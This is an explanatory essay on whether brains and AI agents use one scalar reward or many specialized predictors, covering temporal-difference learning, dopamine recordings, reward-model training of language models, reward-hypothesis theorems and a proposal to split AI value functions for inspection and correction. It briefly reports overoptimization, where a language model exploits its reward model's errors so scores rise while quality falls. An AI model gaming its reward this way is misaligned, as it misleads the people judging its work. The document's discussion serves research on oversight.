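# Many specialized predictors versus a single scalar reward in brains and AI agents

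## Reward signals, learned predictions and the ways to have more than one

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as a rat in a maze, a robot or a chess program, can learn what to do from the results of its own actions. The agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the latest outcome was, but nobody shows it the right move. It gradually changes its *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward over time.

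Most of the theory assumes a *scalar reward*, which is one number at a time. A filling meal near a predator's den gets a single number that covers both the food and the danger. An agent could also receive a *vector reward*, a list with one number for each aspect of the outcome, or learn separate predictions about food and danger, or about the next second and the next hour. Animal brains appear to do a good deal of this, and so do several kinds of AI system.

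### The update rule

Rewards often come late. A rat that takes a wrong turn may run into the dead end only many steps afterwards, and it then has to work out which of its earlier choices was to blame. The usual remedy is a *value function*, a learned prediction of the reward still to come from a given state. Later rewards count for less, and the *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

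V(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

So γ acts as a planning horizon. A reward ten seconds away keeps about 35% of its value when γ is 0.9 per second, but only about 0.2% when γ is 0.53 per second, which is negligible for most purposes.

It might seem that the agent has to wait for all those rewards before it can check its prediction. It doesn't, because the value of a state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. If the two sides disagree, the prediction was off, and the agent can correct it at once:

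V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, r is the reward it got on the way, and α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the correction. The quantity in square brackets is the *prediction error*, often written δ. The method is called temporal-difference learning, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought it into psychology in the early 1980s.

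Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all values starting at zero. On the first trial, the light's value stays at zero because the waiting state that follows it also has value zero. The juice is completely unpredicted (δ = 1), so the value of the waiting state rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to waiting brings no reward but leads to a state now worth 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the light's value becomes 0 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. This increase comes from the learned value of the waiting state, before any juice arrives on that trial.

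| Trial | Error, light to waiting | Value of light afterwards | Error at the juice | Value of waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

By the end of learning, the juice causes no error. The light causes an error of about 0.81 if it comes on at an unpredictable time, because the monkey goes from a state worth roughly nothing to one worth 0.9. If the juice fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1.

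### The classic dopamine account

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that small clusters of cells in the midbrain send to much of the rest of the brain. A single one of these cells makes roughly 500,000 contacts in its target areas, so its signal reaches many places at once. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded these cells in awake monkeys. The cells fired a short burst when a monkey touched a piece of apple or got a squirt of juice. After several days of training with a light that came before the reward, the cells fired the burst in response to the light instead of the reward. When the expected juice did not come, their firing fell below its resting rate at the time the juice was due.

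These match the errors in the toy example in both place and sign. Montague et al. (1996) set out the theory that explains this match. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gave the account its classic form, in which dopamine cells compute δ and broadcast it to areas that use it to correct their predictions and to choose actions.

The model used a single δ partly because the dopamine cells behaved so much alike. Between 55 and 80% of them showed each of the responses, and their bursts did not distinguish apple from juice. The other reason was anatomical: inputs from many brain regions converge on a small group of cells, which the model represents as combining them into one number before sending it out again. The anatomical argument is weaker, because a later simulation study, *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal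 ganglia*, found that even a broad and unspecific dopamine projection can in principle carry an error with many components, though it left open whether the brain uses it that way.

Schultz and colleagues recognized that an agent may learn the wrong thing if its only signal is that an outcome was better than expected, without information about which stimulus or kind of reward was responsible. For example, an animal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. The researchers thought that realistic behaviour needs vector signals about the type of reward, and guessed that other brain structures supply these while dopamine provides the teaching signal.

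The core of the account has held up well. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025), Campbell, Ra and colleagues used light to activate one class of cells in the nucleus accumbens, a reward-related region that receives dopamine, in mice with no training on the task. They tried seven patterns of stimulation, and dopamine release followed the equation each time, with a burst when the input switched on and a dip when it switched off. During steady input, release sat slightly below baseline. Discounting requires this, because if value stays at V, the error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is less than 1. From the size of the effect, they estimated γ at 0.53 per second. Earlier experiments had given 0.56 and about 0.9, so the value is not settled.

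The objections to the study mostly concern its scope. When light-driven dopamine replaced a real reward, the learned burst at the cue was only about 5% of the response to unexpected water. In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the psychologist Kauê Costa points out that the team measured changes in facial movement, not in choices. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed a rival theory in which dopamine marks whether one event caused another, says in the same article that the results don't totally rule out his theory. Both points are fair, but neither gives much support to the view that the match with the equation is an accident.

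The classic account's claim that there is only one error signal is less well supported. The review *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* keeps the prediction-error idea but concludes that a purely scalar signal cannot explain the range of dopamine responses across tasks and brain regions.

### Innate signals and learned predictors

A thirsty monkey responds to the taste of juice without having to learn to. This response is an *innate signal*, which the genome sets up, and others exist for pain, warmth and much else. The light means nothing to the monkey until experience links it to the juice. This learned link is a *learned predictor*, and the innate signal trains it.

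*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, divides the whole brain along this line. A "Learning Subsystem", including the cortex and the striatum (which contains the nucleus accumbens), starts more or less blank and learns during life. A "Steering Subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem is mostly hardwired. According to *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk article for general readers, the hardwired part sets the goals and reward signals that shape the learning.

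Digestive enzymes illustrate the division of labour between innate circuits and learned predictors. An innate circuit can detect that food is in the gut and enzymes are short, but by then it is late to start making them. A predictor trained on that signal can start production when the animal smells food. Byrnes suspects that the brain runs many such predictors in parallel, for things like pain in the arm, goosebumps or the release of stress hormones, and that the value function of reinforcement learning is one of them, though he admits he has no decisive proof.

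In the equation, the reward r is one number, but probably no single place in the brain holds it. It is better read as shorthand for the combined effect of many innate signals. An animal might therefore have dozens of innate signals and only one learned value, or dozens of both.

### How reward models train language models

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Developers then collect pairs of answers to the same question and have people, or another AI system, pick the better one. They train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score R so that the scores reproduce these choices. The usual rule sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))), so if A scores one point higher, judges should prefer it about 73% of the time. The language model, now the policy, writes new answers, the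 reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the simplest case, a whole page of text receives a single score. For mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic check of the answer instead of the reward model or alongside it.

The monkey's signal for juice is innate, whereas a reward model is a learned guess about what people would prefer. A policy trained against that guess for long enough tends to exploit its errors, so the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

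### Four meanings of "many predictors"

People who say that brains or AI systems use many predictors may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Predictors can have **different targets**, so that one tracks food and another tracks threat. The update rule stays the same, but any signal of interest can replace the reward r, and the resulting predictor is called a *general value function*. In the brain, *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* cites reports of mammalian dopamine cells that respond to good outcomes, bad outcomes, novelty or threat. In AI, a *multi-head reward model* has separate outputs for separate qualities of an answer, such as correctness and safety.

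Predictors can share a target but have different time horizons, set by the discount factor γ, so that one covers the next second and another the next minute. Researchers recording from mice have found dopamine cells that discount at different rates. In AI, *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) builds a learner out of many "micro-agents", each with its own discount factor.

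Several predictors can learn different points of the same outcome distribution. Suppose a jump across a gap earns a reward of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with even odds. The ordinary update rule settles at 5, a result that never happens. A predictor that weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones settles at 7.5, where the upward and downward updates balance, 3 × (10 − V) = V. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. A set of predictors with different biases maps out the spread of possible returns, an approach called *distributional reinforcement learning*. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) describes its success in AI agents that play Atari games. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that dopamine cells do the same, with some tuned to large rewards and others to small ones.

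**Several predictors can share the same target** and differ only through accidents of training or noise. The AI example is a *reward model ensemble*, several reward models that learn to predict the same judgements. The brain example comes from *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error* (Eshel, Tian and colleagues, 2016), which describes recordings from 40 identified dopamine cells in mice given drops of water of various sizes. The cells' responses to the largest drop ranged from 2 to almost 30 spikes per second above baseline, yet a single curve, scaled up or down for each cell, explained on average 84% of the variance in a cell's responses.

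One reason to have copies is that averaging them reduces error, but only the error they don't share. If each of n copies has error variance σ² and any two copies' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. With ρ = 0.5, this variance stays above half that of a single copy, however many copies there are. Eshel and colleagues found that the trial-to-trial noise of neighbouring dopamine cells was strongly correlated, so pooling the cells would reduce the noise less than if it were independent. Averaging reward models likewise helps less when they all learned from the same mistaken judgements.

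It isn't always obvious which of the four one is looking at. Eshel and colleagues tested whether their cells needed different thresholds, found that they didn't, and concluded that the cells were scaled versions of each other. Four years later Dabney and colleagues, including the earlier study's senior scientist, reported results from a task with the same range of drop sizes. They found that the drop size at which a cell neither speeds up nor slows down varies from cell to cell by more than noise would explain, and they interpreted this as evidence of a distribution.

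### The two questions

An agent can't both approach food and run from it, so however many predictions it has, it must combine its separate evaluations into one number or one ranking. This step is called *scalarization*, and it raises the question of how much of the separation remains afterward. Supporters of separate predictions hope they will make agents more robust and easier to understand. The thirsty animal of Schultz and colleagues would do better if it predicted food and water separately, and a language model might be harder to lead astray if it had to satisfy several scores instead of one. Does this happen in practice, and with which of the four kinds? As for understanding, if a predictor for threat really predicts threat, an observer could see that an agent turned back because of danger and not for lack of appetite. But can people read separate predictions this way, and do the predictions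 still mean what their labels suggest after training?

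## Mathematical results: when one number is enough

The most common way to turn several evaluations into one is a weighted sum. With a weighted sum, splitting the value into parts provably changes none of the agent's choices.

### The linear identity

Suppose the reward at every step is r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …, or Σ mᵢrᵢ for short, with weights mᵢ that never change. The subscript here marks the kind of reward, not the time step. For a rat, r₁ might be food and r₂ pain, with a negative m₂. Let Vᵢ be a value function that predicts component i alone, with the same discount factor γ for every component. Then

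V(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ mᵢrᵢ(t)] = Σᵢ mᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)] = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(s)

where E stands for the expected value and t counts steps into the future. The middle step only changes the order of addition.

The equality also holds during learning. If all the predictors start at zero and share a learning rate, the single prediction error is the weighted sum of the separate ones, δ = Σ mᵢδᵢ, so each update changes V and Σ mᵢVᵢ by the same amount. An agent that keeps a table of twenty predictions and takes their weighted sum will match an agent with one prediction on every trial, including its mistakes.

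The values of the separate rewards add up to the value of their total if every predictor evaluates what the whole agent will actually do. Suppose a rat can enter corridor X, which forks to food worth 1 and water worth 1, with time for only one of them, or corridor Y, which leads to a spot with 0.7 of each. If the food predictor learned from trips that always ended at the food, and the water predictor from trips that always ended at the water, each gives X a value of 1. The sum is 2, against 1.4 for Y, so the rat picks X but gets only 1. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that if sub-agents each learn the best behaviour for their own reward, summing their values does not give the best behaviour overall, though this approximation takes little computation and has worked well in practice.

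### The reward hypothesis and its critics

A weighted sum is only one way to combine goals. The harder question is whether a single reward can represent every goal. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of one scalar signal.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed a different hypothesis, that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities would emerge in an agent that maximizes almost any reward in a rich enough world. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals about the location. Their main evidence was AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, and learned by itself to balance attack against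 defence. They also wrote in passing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. The linear identity supports the claim about weighted combinations, and most of the later theorems concern the other two.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that rewards should be vectors. They agreed that a scalar is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but thought that a weighted sum rules out some sensible trade-offs and that an agent built on such a sum would be hard to keep safe. Their best example is a self-driving car trained on one fixed mix of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes expensive, the car has to learn again from a new reward. A car that kept the factors separate and learned good policies for several mixes could switch at once.

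They also argued, less convincingly, that animals have no single primary objective, since pain needs a response now and hunger can wait for hours. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), who themselves criticize the reward hypothesis, accept in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that having many drives doesn't by itself refute it. A fixed rule for combining the drives produces one scalar, and if the weights shift with the animal's condition, that condition can count as part of the state. For example, a meal could give a reward of 5 when the animal is hungry and 0 when it is full, which is still one number at a time.

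### Five axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions under which Sutton is right. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The conditions are five axioms:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is that it doesn't mind.
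- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for apple or chocolate to a toss of the same coin for banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if the agent likes apples best and chocolate least, some odds of apple against chocolate are exactly as good to it as a certain banana.
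- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same event t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), and changes nothing else.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when some utility function u ranks gambles by their average utility. Preferences between gambles can express how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, without assigning numbers to the outcomes. The fifth axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two gambles. One gives "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ) and B otherwise, and the other gives "t, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ) and A otherwise.

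Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the latest event, such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h. This is the familiar value equation, except that the discount may vary from event to event. A reward that depends only on the latest experience is a *Markov reward*, and nearly all of the debate concerns rewards of this type.

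If the fifth axiom fails and the other four hold, a scalar reward still exists. The designer can set the reward at each step to the resulting change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h), where h is the history so far and t is the new step. When these rewards are summed over a history, the intermediate utilities cancel and only the final utility is left. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which a real agent may be unable to remember or compute, so a good part of the dispute over one number versus many is about memory.

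### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each type, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one such task, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the robot's state is only its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

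A smaller case shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms and can make move 1 or move 2 in each. The designer accepts only policies that use different moves in the two rooms, which are (1, 2) and (2, 1). If both are optimal, then both moves are optimal in each room, because each move belongs to an optimal policy. But then (1, 1) and (2, 2) are optimal too, and the designer doesn't accept those.

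The agent lacks memory here. If its state included its last move, a scalar reward could favor switching. Bowling and colleagues give the same explanation. The preference violates temporal γ-indifference because what is good in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first, and adding that information to the state fixes the problem. Adding reward channels would also work. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards can characterize it, though Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power requires violating at least one axiom.

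Tasks with no matching reward are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in almost every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets had one. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but the designer must know the environment to use it. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

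Abel and Ho (2026) overstate the main theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals* when they say it holds in every finite environment. In an environment with one state and two actions, there are only three possible sets of acceptable policies, and a reward can express each of them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, acknowledge a good defence of scalar rewards. If the designer wants a particular deterministic policy, and the right action depends only on the current state, a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for any other makes that policy optimal, so one number is always enough to specify the best policy. Skalse and Abate still think the ranking of all policies matters, because training in a complicated world rarely finds the best one. If a robot ends up with a mediocre policy, the reward should at least have steered it away from the terrible ones.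 The defence also assumes that the designer already knows the right action in every state, which would leave little need for reinforcement learning.

### Minimums, budgets, priorities and risk

Skalse and Abate studied agents that have several rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their totals. They proved that if any scalar Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, a scalar Markov reward therefore can't reproduce the ranking from a rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum.

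Suppose a rat goes to food with probability p and to water otherwise, and gets 10 units of whichever it chooses. It expects 10p units of food and 10(1 − p) of water. If it wants to maximize the smaller of these two amounts, its best choice is p = ½, which gives 5 of each. A scalar reward of a for choosing food and b for choosing water gives an expected reward of ap + b(1 − p). This is linear in p, so no values of a and b make p = ½ the only best choice.

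Hamidi and Deacon argue that biological drives often work as limits, because too much heat or too little water kills. A goal like "gather food within a survival budget" breaks the independence axiom. Suppose the budget allows a 5% risk of death. Plan A brings 10 units of food at 8% risk and plan B brings 4 at 2%, so the animal must choose B. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the animal carries out its plan or stays safely in its burrow. Plan A then brings 5 units on average at 4% risk and plan B brings 2 at 1%, so both fit the budget and the animal prefers A. The axiom rules out this reversal because both plans were combined with the same chance of staying in the burrow.

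Other goals put safety strictly first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem from the 1950s by Melvin Hausner, which shows that preferences satisfying the first three axioms but not continuity can still be represented numerically, but by a vector. The agent compares vectors entry by entry, the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose some outcome is so bad that no gain makes up for even a tiny chance of it. An agent with a scalar reward and a finite penalty M for disaster will still accept a probability p of disaster if p is small enough that the gain exceeds pM. An agent that compares safety first and ordinary reward second will refuse, but it will also give up any amount of ordinary reward for the slightest reduction in danger. Nearly every action changes the danger a little, so an agent with precise risk estimates would rarely use the second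 number.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. But reward arrives step by step, and whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent already has. For discount factors of at least 0.5, Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories the same way, their totals differ only by a scale factor and a constant. No Markov reward can therefore represent a risk-averse utility of another Markov reward's total.

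I don't think this strictly refutes the remark by Silver and colleagues that scalar rewards can represent attitudes to risk. In their setup, the environment sends the reward and may depend on the entire history, so a scalar reward that depends on past winnings can represent risk aversion.

For some tasks, the difficulty has little to do with the number of rewards. An ordinary reward depends only on what the agent does, but the task "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate show that each environment has a reward that works for this task, but no single reward works in all environments. Writing down the reward for a given environment would mean listing every state from which the start is reachable, and extra reward channels wouldn't supply that knowledge.

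### Objectives with different discount factors

The linear identity needs one discount factor for all components. If the factors differ, an agent that maximizes even a plain sum of the components can reverse its preference as rewards get closer. Let A be a reward of 1 that the agent discounts with γ = 0.5, and B a reward of 0.6 that it discounts with γ = 0.9. If both are available now, the agent prefers A, which is worth 1 against 0.6. If both are one step away, it prefers B, because A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.54. An agent that plans ahead therefore intends to take B but takes A when the time comes. With a shared discount factor this can't happen, because a delay multiplies both values by the same number.

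Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how badly this can go. An agent chooses at every step between play, worth 0.5 with γ = 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with γ = 0.9. It adds up the two values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

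The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the agent faces the same table tomorrow, so it plays again and ends up following the worst plan on the list.

Pitis proved that no fixed combination avoids the problem. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, if the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are indifferent whenever every component is, the combined value must be a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Evaluating tomorrow's prospects today multiplies V₁ by γ₁ and V₂ by γ₂. For the agent to rank those prospects the same way today and tomorrow, the whole sum must be multiplied by a single factor γ. That requires w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ, so the discount factors must be equal unless a weight is zero.

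The agent can avoid this problem by multiplying each weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step. After one round of play, the weights on play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing again before working is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, and starting work is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work. This takes one extra stored number per objective, and the combined reward is still a scalar, but it is no longer Markov. Pitis is uneasy about this result because the agent's initial preferences then govern all its later choices. As a compromise, he suggests letting the old weights fade slowly.

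More recent work confirms that the difficulty comes from mixing horizons. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers two people who receive identical rewards but discount them by 2/3 and 1/3 per step. The best time to stop waiting depends on that pair of numbers, whereas with a shared discount factor the best action depends only on the current state. Vector rewards don't automatically solve this. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that the main multi-objective methods each handle non-linear effects on one timescale, and that none handles several timescales in the same problem.

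### Byrnes's proposal

In 2021, Steve Byrnes proposed splitting a future AI system's reward into components, even though a weighted sum with one discount factor would lead to the same choices. The system would learn a separate value function for each component and add up the values to compare plans. It would also add up the prediction errors and use the total to train its policy, exactly as a scalar agent does. He wanted the same behaviour with a more detailed internal record. He guessed that this would take a few percent more computation, since a large network with twenty value outputs is hardly bigger than a network with one. Using a separate policy for each component would take several times as much computation.

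One of his reasons was to make the system easier to inspect. An overseer can see from a single value that the system rates a thought highly, but not whether it does so because the thought would help carry out yesterday's command, last week's command or something else. Separate values might show this, but experiments are needed to find out whether people can read them in practice.

His other reason was that mistakes can be corrected faster. If designers remove a mistaken part of the reward, a scalar value function still has to unlearn it step by step. Suppose juice stops being rewarding for the monkey that has learned that a light (value 0.9) leads to a waiting state (value 1) and then juice. With a learning rate of 0.5, the waiting state drops to 0.5 after one trial, but the light stays at 0.9. After the second trial the light is still at 0.675. If juice has its own value function, setting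 that function's weight to zero makes the light's value zero at once. The Reward Bases model of dopamine uses the same arithmetic to explain how an animal's choices could follow its changing needs.

The policy doesn't change at once, so the system's old habits would still come up as options, but Byrnes argued that they would look unappealing as soon as the system evaluated them. He thought the scheme could probably be one effective part of an approach to controlling AI, because dangerous plans are likely to be new ones that the system has to evaluate. But he expected it to help only at the margin.

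I find this persuasive for removing a reward and less so for redirecting an agent, because the separate values describe what the agent used to do. If it always walked past the water to get the juice after turning left, its water value for turning left is zero. If the juice weight is then set to zero, turning left looks worthless although there is water there, and the agent has to learn a new water value for turning left. A planner that imagines future outcomes and looks up their current rewards doesn't have this problem, but it also doesn't need the stored values as much.

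A more basic objection applies to every scheme of this kind. If an agent with a list of values V picks the option with the highest S(V), where S is the rule for combining those values, then S(V) is itself a scalar objective, and V is only an intermediate step in computing it.

If an agent combines its separate predictions, V, into one number, S(V), using a weighted sum, a single scalar reward can produce the same behaviour as long as the weights stay fixed. A scalar learner keeps only the total, though, and the parts can't be recovered from it, since a total of 1 might be 1 + 0 or 3 − 2. With other combining rules, S(V) is usually not a quantity that a scalar learner could have learned from a Markov reward. Suppose the first step brings food worth 1 and no water, the second brings water worth 1 and no food, and there is no discounting. If S takes the smaller of the two totals, S(V) is 1.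 A learner that received the smaller of the two rewards at each step would get 0 both times, for a total of 0. The agent does end up with one number, but it needs the separate predictions to calculate it.

### Agents that learn imperfectly

All these theorems compare exact values, but real agents have only estimates. Abel and colleagues state that they ignore the part reward plays in shaping learning. A reward defines the task, but it also guides learning, and two rewards with the same best policy can differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns from them. The linear identity depends on exact values or on a table with one entry per state. When one neural network produces twenty outputs, the separate targets change what the network learns internally, and the errors in those outputs need not add up to the error a single output would have made. Byrnes expected splitting the reward to improve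 the fit, because it gives the network information about how the reward works. The fit could also get worse, for example if a rare component has too few examples to learn from.

A proof that no scalar reward expresses a task exactly doesn't show how much an agent loses by using an approximate one. Skalse and Abate list bounding that loss as a problem for future work. A very large penalty for disaster might approximate strict priority well enough for most purposes. For discounting, there is some evidence that the theory matters in practice. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a time-consistent learner, whose policy can change over time as general forms of discounting require, reached high returns faster than an earlier method whose policy can't.

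The proofs take the component rewards as given. If a reward model overrates confident answers, splitting its score into parts that add up to the same total won't correct the error. Separate scores could help with overoptimization only if their errors differed or if they were combined by something other than a fixed sum. The axioms don't determine how often either is true of trained networks.

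## Recordings and lesions: separate dopamine signals for food, water, threat and movement

Steve Byrnes suggests that the brain runs many learned predictors in parallel, which he calls *thought assessors*. Experiments on animals can test this idea. In his model, when a mouse considers walking to a stream, one assessor estimates how much water the mouse would taste and another how much pain it would feel. The hardwired Steering Subsystem combines the estimates to evaluate the plan. If the mouse goes, innate signals for water and pain each correct the matching assessor.

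Every assessor therefore needs its own correction signal. Dopamine cells could supply it, though the hypothesis doesn't require the messenger to be dopamine. If dopamine cells do supply it, some of them should respond to water but not to food. Their response should move from the water to whatever predicts it, as it did from juice to the light in Schultz's cells. An animal that loses these cells should have trouble learning about water but not about food. The experiments on water show part of this pattern, and those on electric shocks come closer to showing all of it.

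### Water in the blood and food in the gut

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded single dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), one of the midbrain clusters, using a tiny implanted lens and a protein that glows when the cells are active. Mice that had gone without water overnight could drink from a bottle for five minutes, and 22% of the cells became active as the mice licked. A second wave of activity, in 39% of the cells, began about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, after the bottle had been removed.

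Water takes about that long to reach the blood. Mice that drank a similar amount of strong salt solution, which dehydrates them, showed no second wave. Water pumped straight into the stomach produced the second wave without any drinking. Injecting water activated many cells and injecting concentrated salt inhibited many, in step with changes in how concentrated the blood was. Drugs that lowered blood volume or blood pressure had much smaller effects, so the cells seem to track blood concentration specifically.

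The researchers then pumped a liquid diet into the stomach. About 10% of the cells became active during the infusion and 13% afterwards. How strongly a cell responded to water did not predict how strongly it responded to food at the same stage. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because a cell that responded to water by one route usually responded to it by the others. Food and water in the mouth triggered dopamine release in many regions, including the nucleus accumbens, while nutrients in the gut triggered it mainly in the basolateral amygdala, which helps animals learn about food and danger.

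Grove and colleagues tested whether the late signal matters for learning by giving mice two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one flavour made a pump put water in the mouse's stomach, and each lick of the other made it put in salt solution. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with water, even in tests with the pump off. In a second version, mice had just ten minutes with each drink, and the researchers silenced their VTA dopamine cells only after taking the drink away. These mice did not learn to prefer either flavour.

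The silencing affected all the VTA's dopamine cells, so it shows that dopamine after a drink is necessary, but not that the water-tuned cells are. It is also unclear whether the late wave is a prediction error. Dopamine release during licking changed with training, which fits a learned prediction, but the late wave might directly reflect the state of the blood.

The classic account has trouble with the delay in any case. With a discount factor of 0.53 per second, water that reaches the blood ten minutes later is worth 0.53⁶⁰⁰ of its full value, which is effectively zero. The brain must link the flavour to the water over a much longer horizon or in some other way.

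### Tones that predict food or water

The division is much weaker for cues from outside the body. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice with two tones, one for food and one for water, which were available at separate ports. Hungry mice earned the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials, and thirsty mice did nearly the reverse.

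Most of the VTA cells responded to both tones (72% of 84 cells in hungry mice and 62% of 69 cells in thirsty mice). Cells that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. In hungry mice, the peak response was about three times as high after the food tone as after the water tone, while in thirsty mice it was higher after the water tone. When the researchers activated hunger-promoting cells in the hypothalamus of mice that had eaten their fill, the average response to the food tone rose to about two and a half times its previous size, and the response to the water tone didn't change significantly.

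This looks like the weighted sum from the previous section, δ = Σ mᵢδᵢ, with hunger setting the weight on food and thirst the weight on water. Mamaligas and colleagues point out that a general change in how easily dopamine cells fire would have affected both tones. The weighting therefore probably happens before the signals reach these cells. Separate predictors for food and water may exist upstream, but their signals have largely merged by the VTA.

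The merging isn't complete. The response to one tone accounted for only 25 to 30% of the variance in the response to the other, so there may be some specialization. The researchers also couldn't track the same cells across hungry and thirsty days. They suggest that dopamine cells may process external cues and signals from inside the body according to different principles.

### Shocks in the tail of the striatum

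The best evidence for a dedicated predictor comes from the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, which gets dopamine from a separate group of cells at the side of the midbrain. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, recorded the dopamine fibres there while male mice learned that a tone meant a foot shock. At first, the fibres responded strongly to the shock but not to the tone. Over five pairings, the shock response shrank and the tone response grew. In well-trained mice, an unexpected shock caused a bigger response than one that followed the tone. When the tones and shocks came at unrelated times, the tone response did not grow.

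Unexpected rewards caused only a weak response, and bigger rewards didn't make it larger. The researchers then destroyed the dopamine cells that supply the tail with a toxin, and tested groups of 6 to 12 mice on several kinds of learning:

| What the mice had to learn | Effect of losing the tail's dopamine |
|---|---|
| A tone predicts a shock | Impaired |
| A light predicts a shock | Impaired |
| A place predicts shocks | None |
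| A tone predicts a reward | None |
| A tone predicts a shock, learned before the lesion | None on remembering it |

The last row matters because it rules out the possibility that the lesioned mice simply couldn't hear the tone or freeze.

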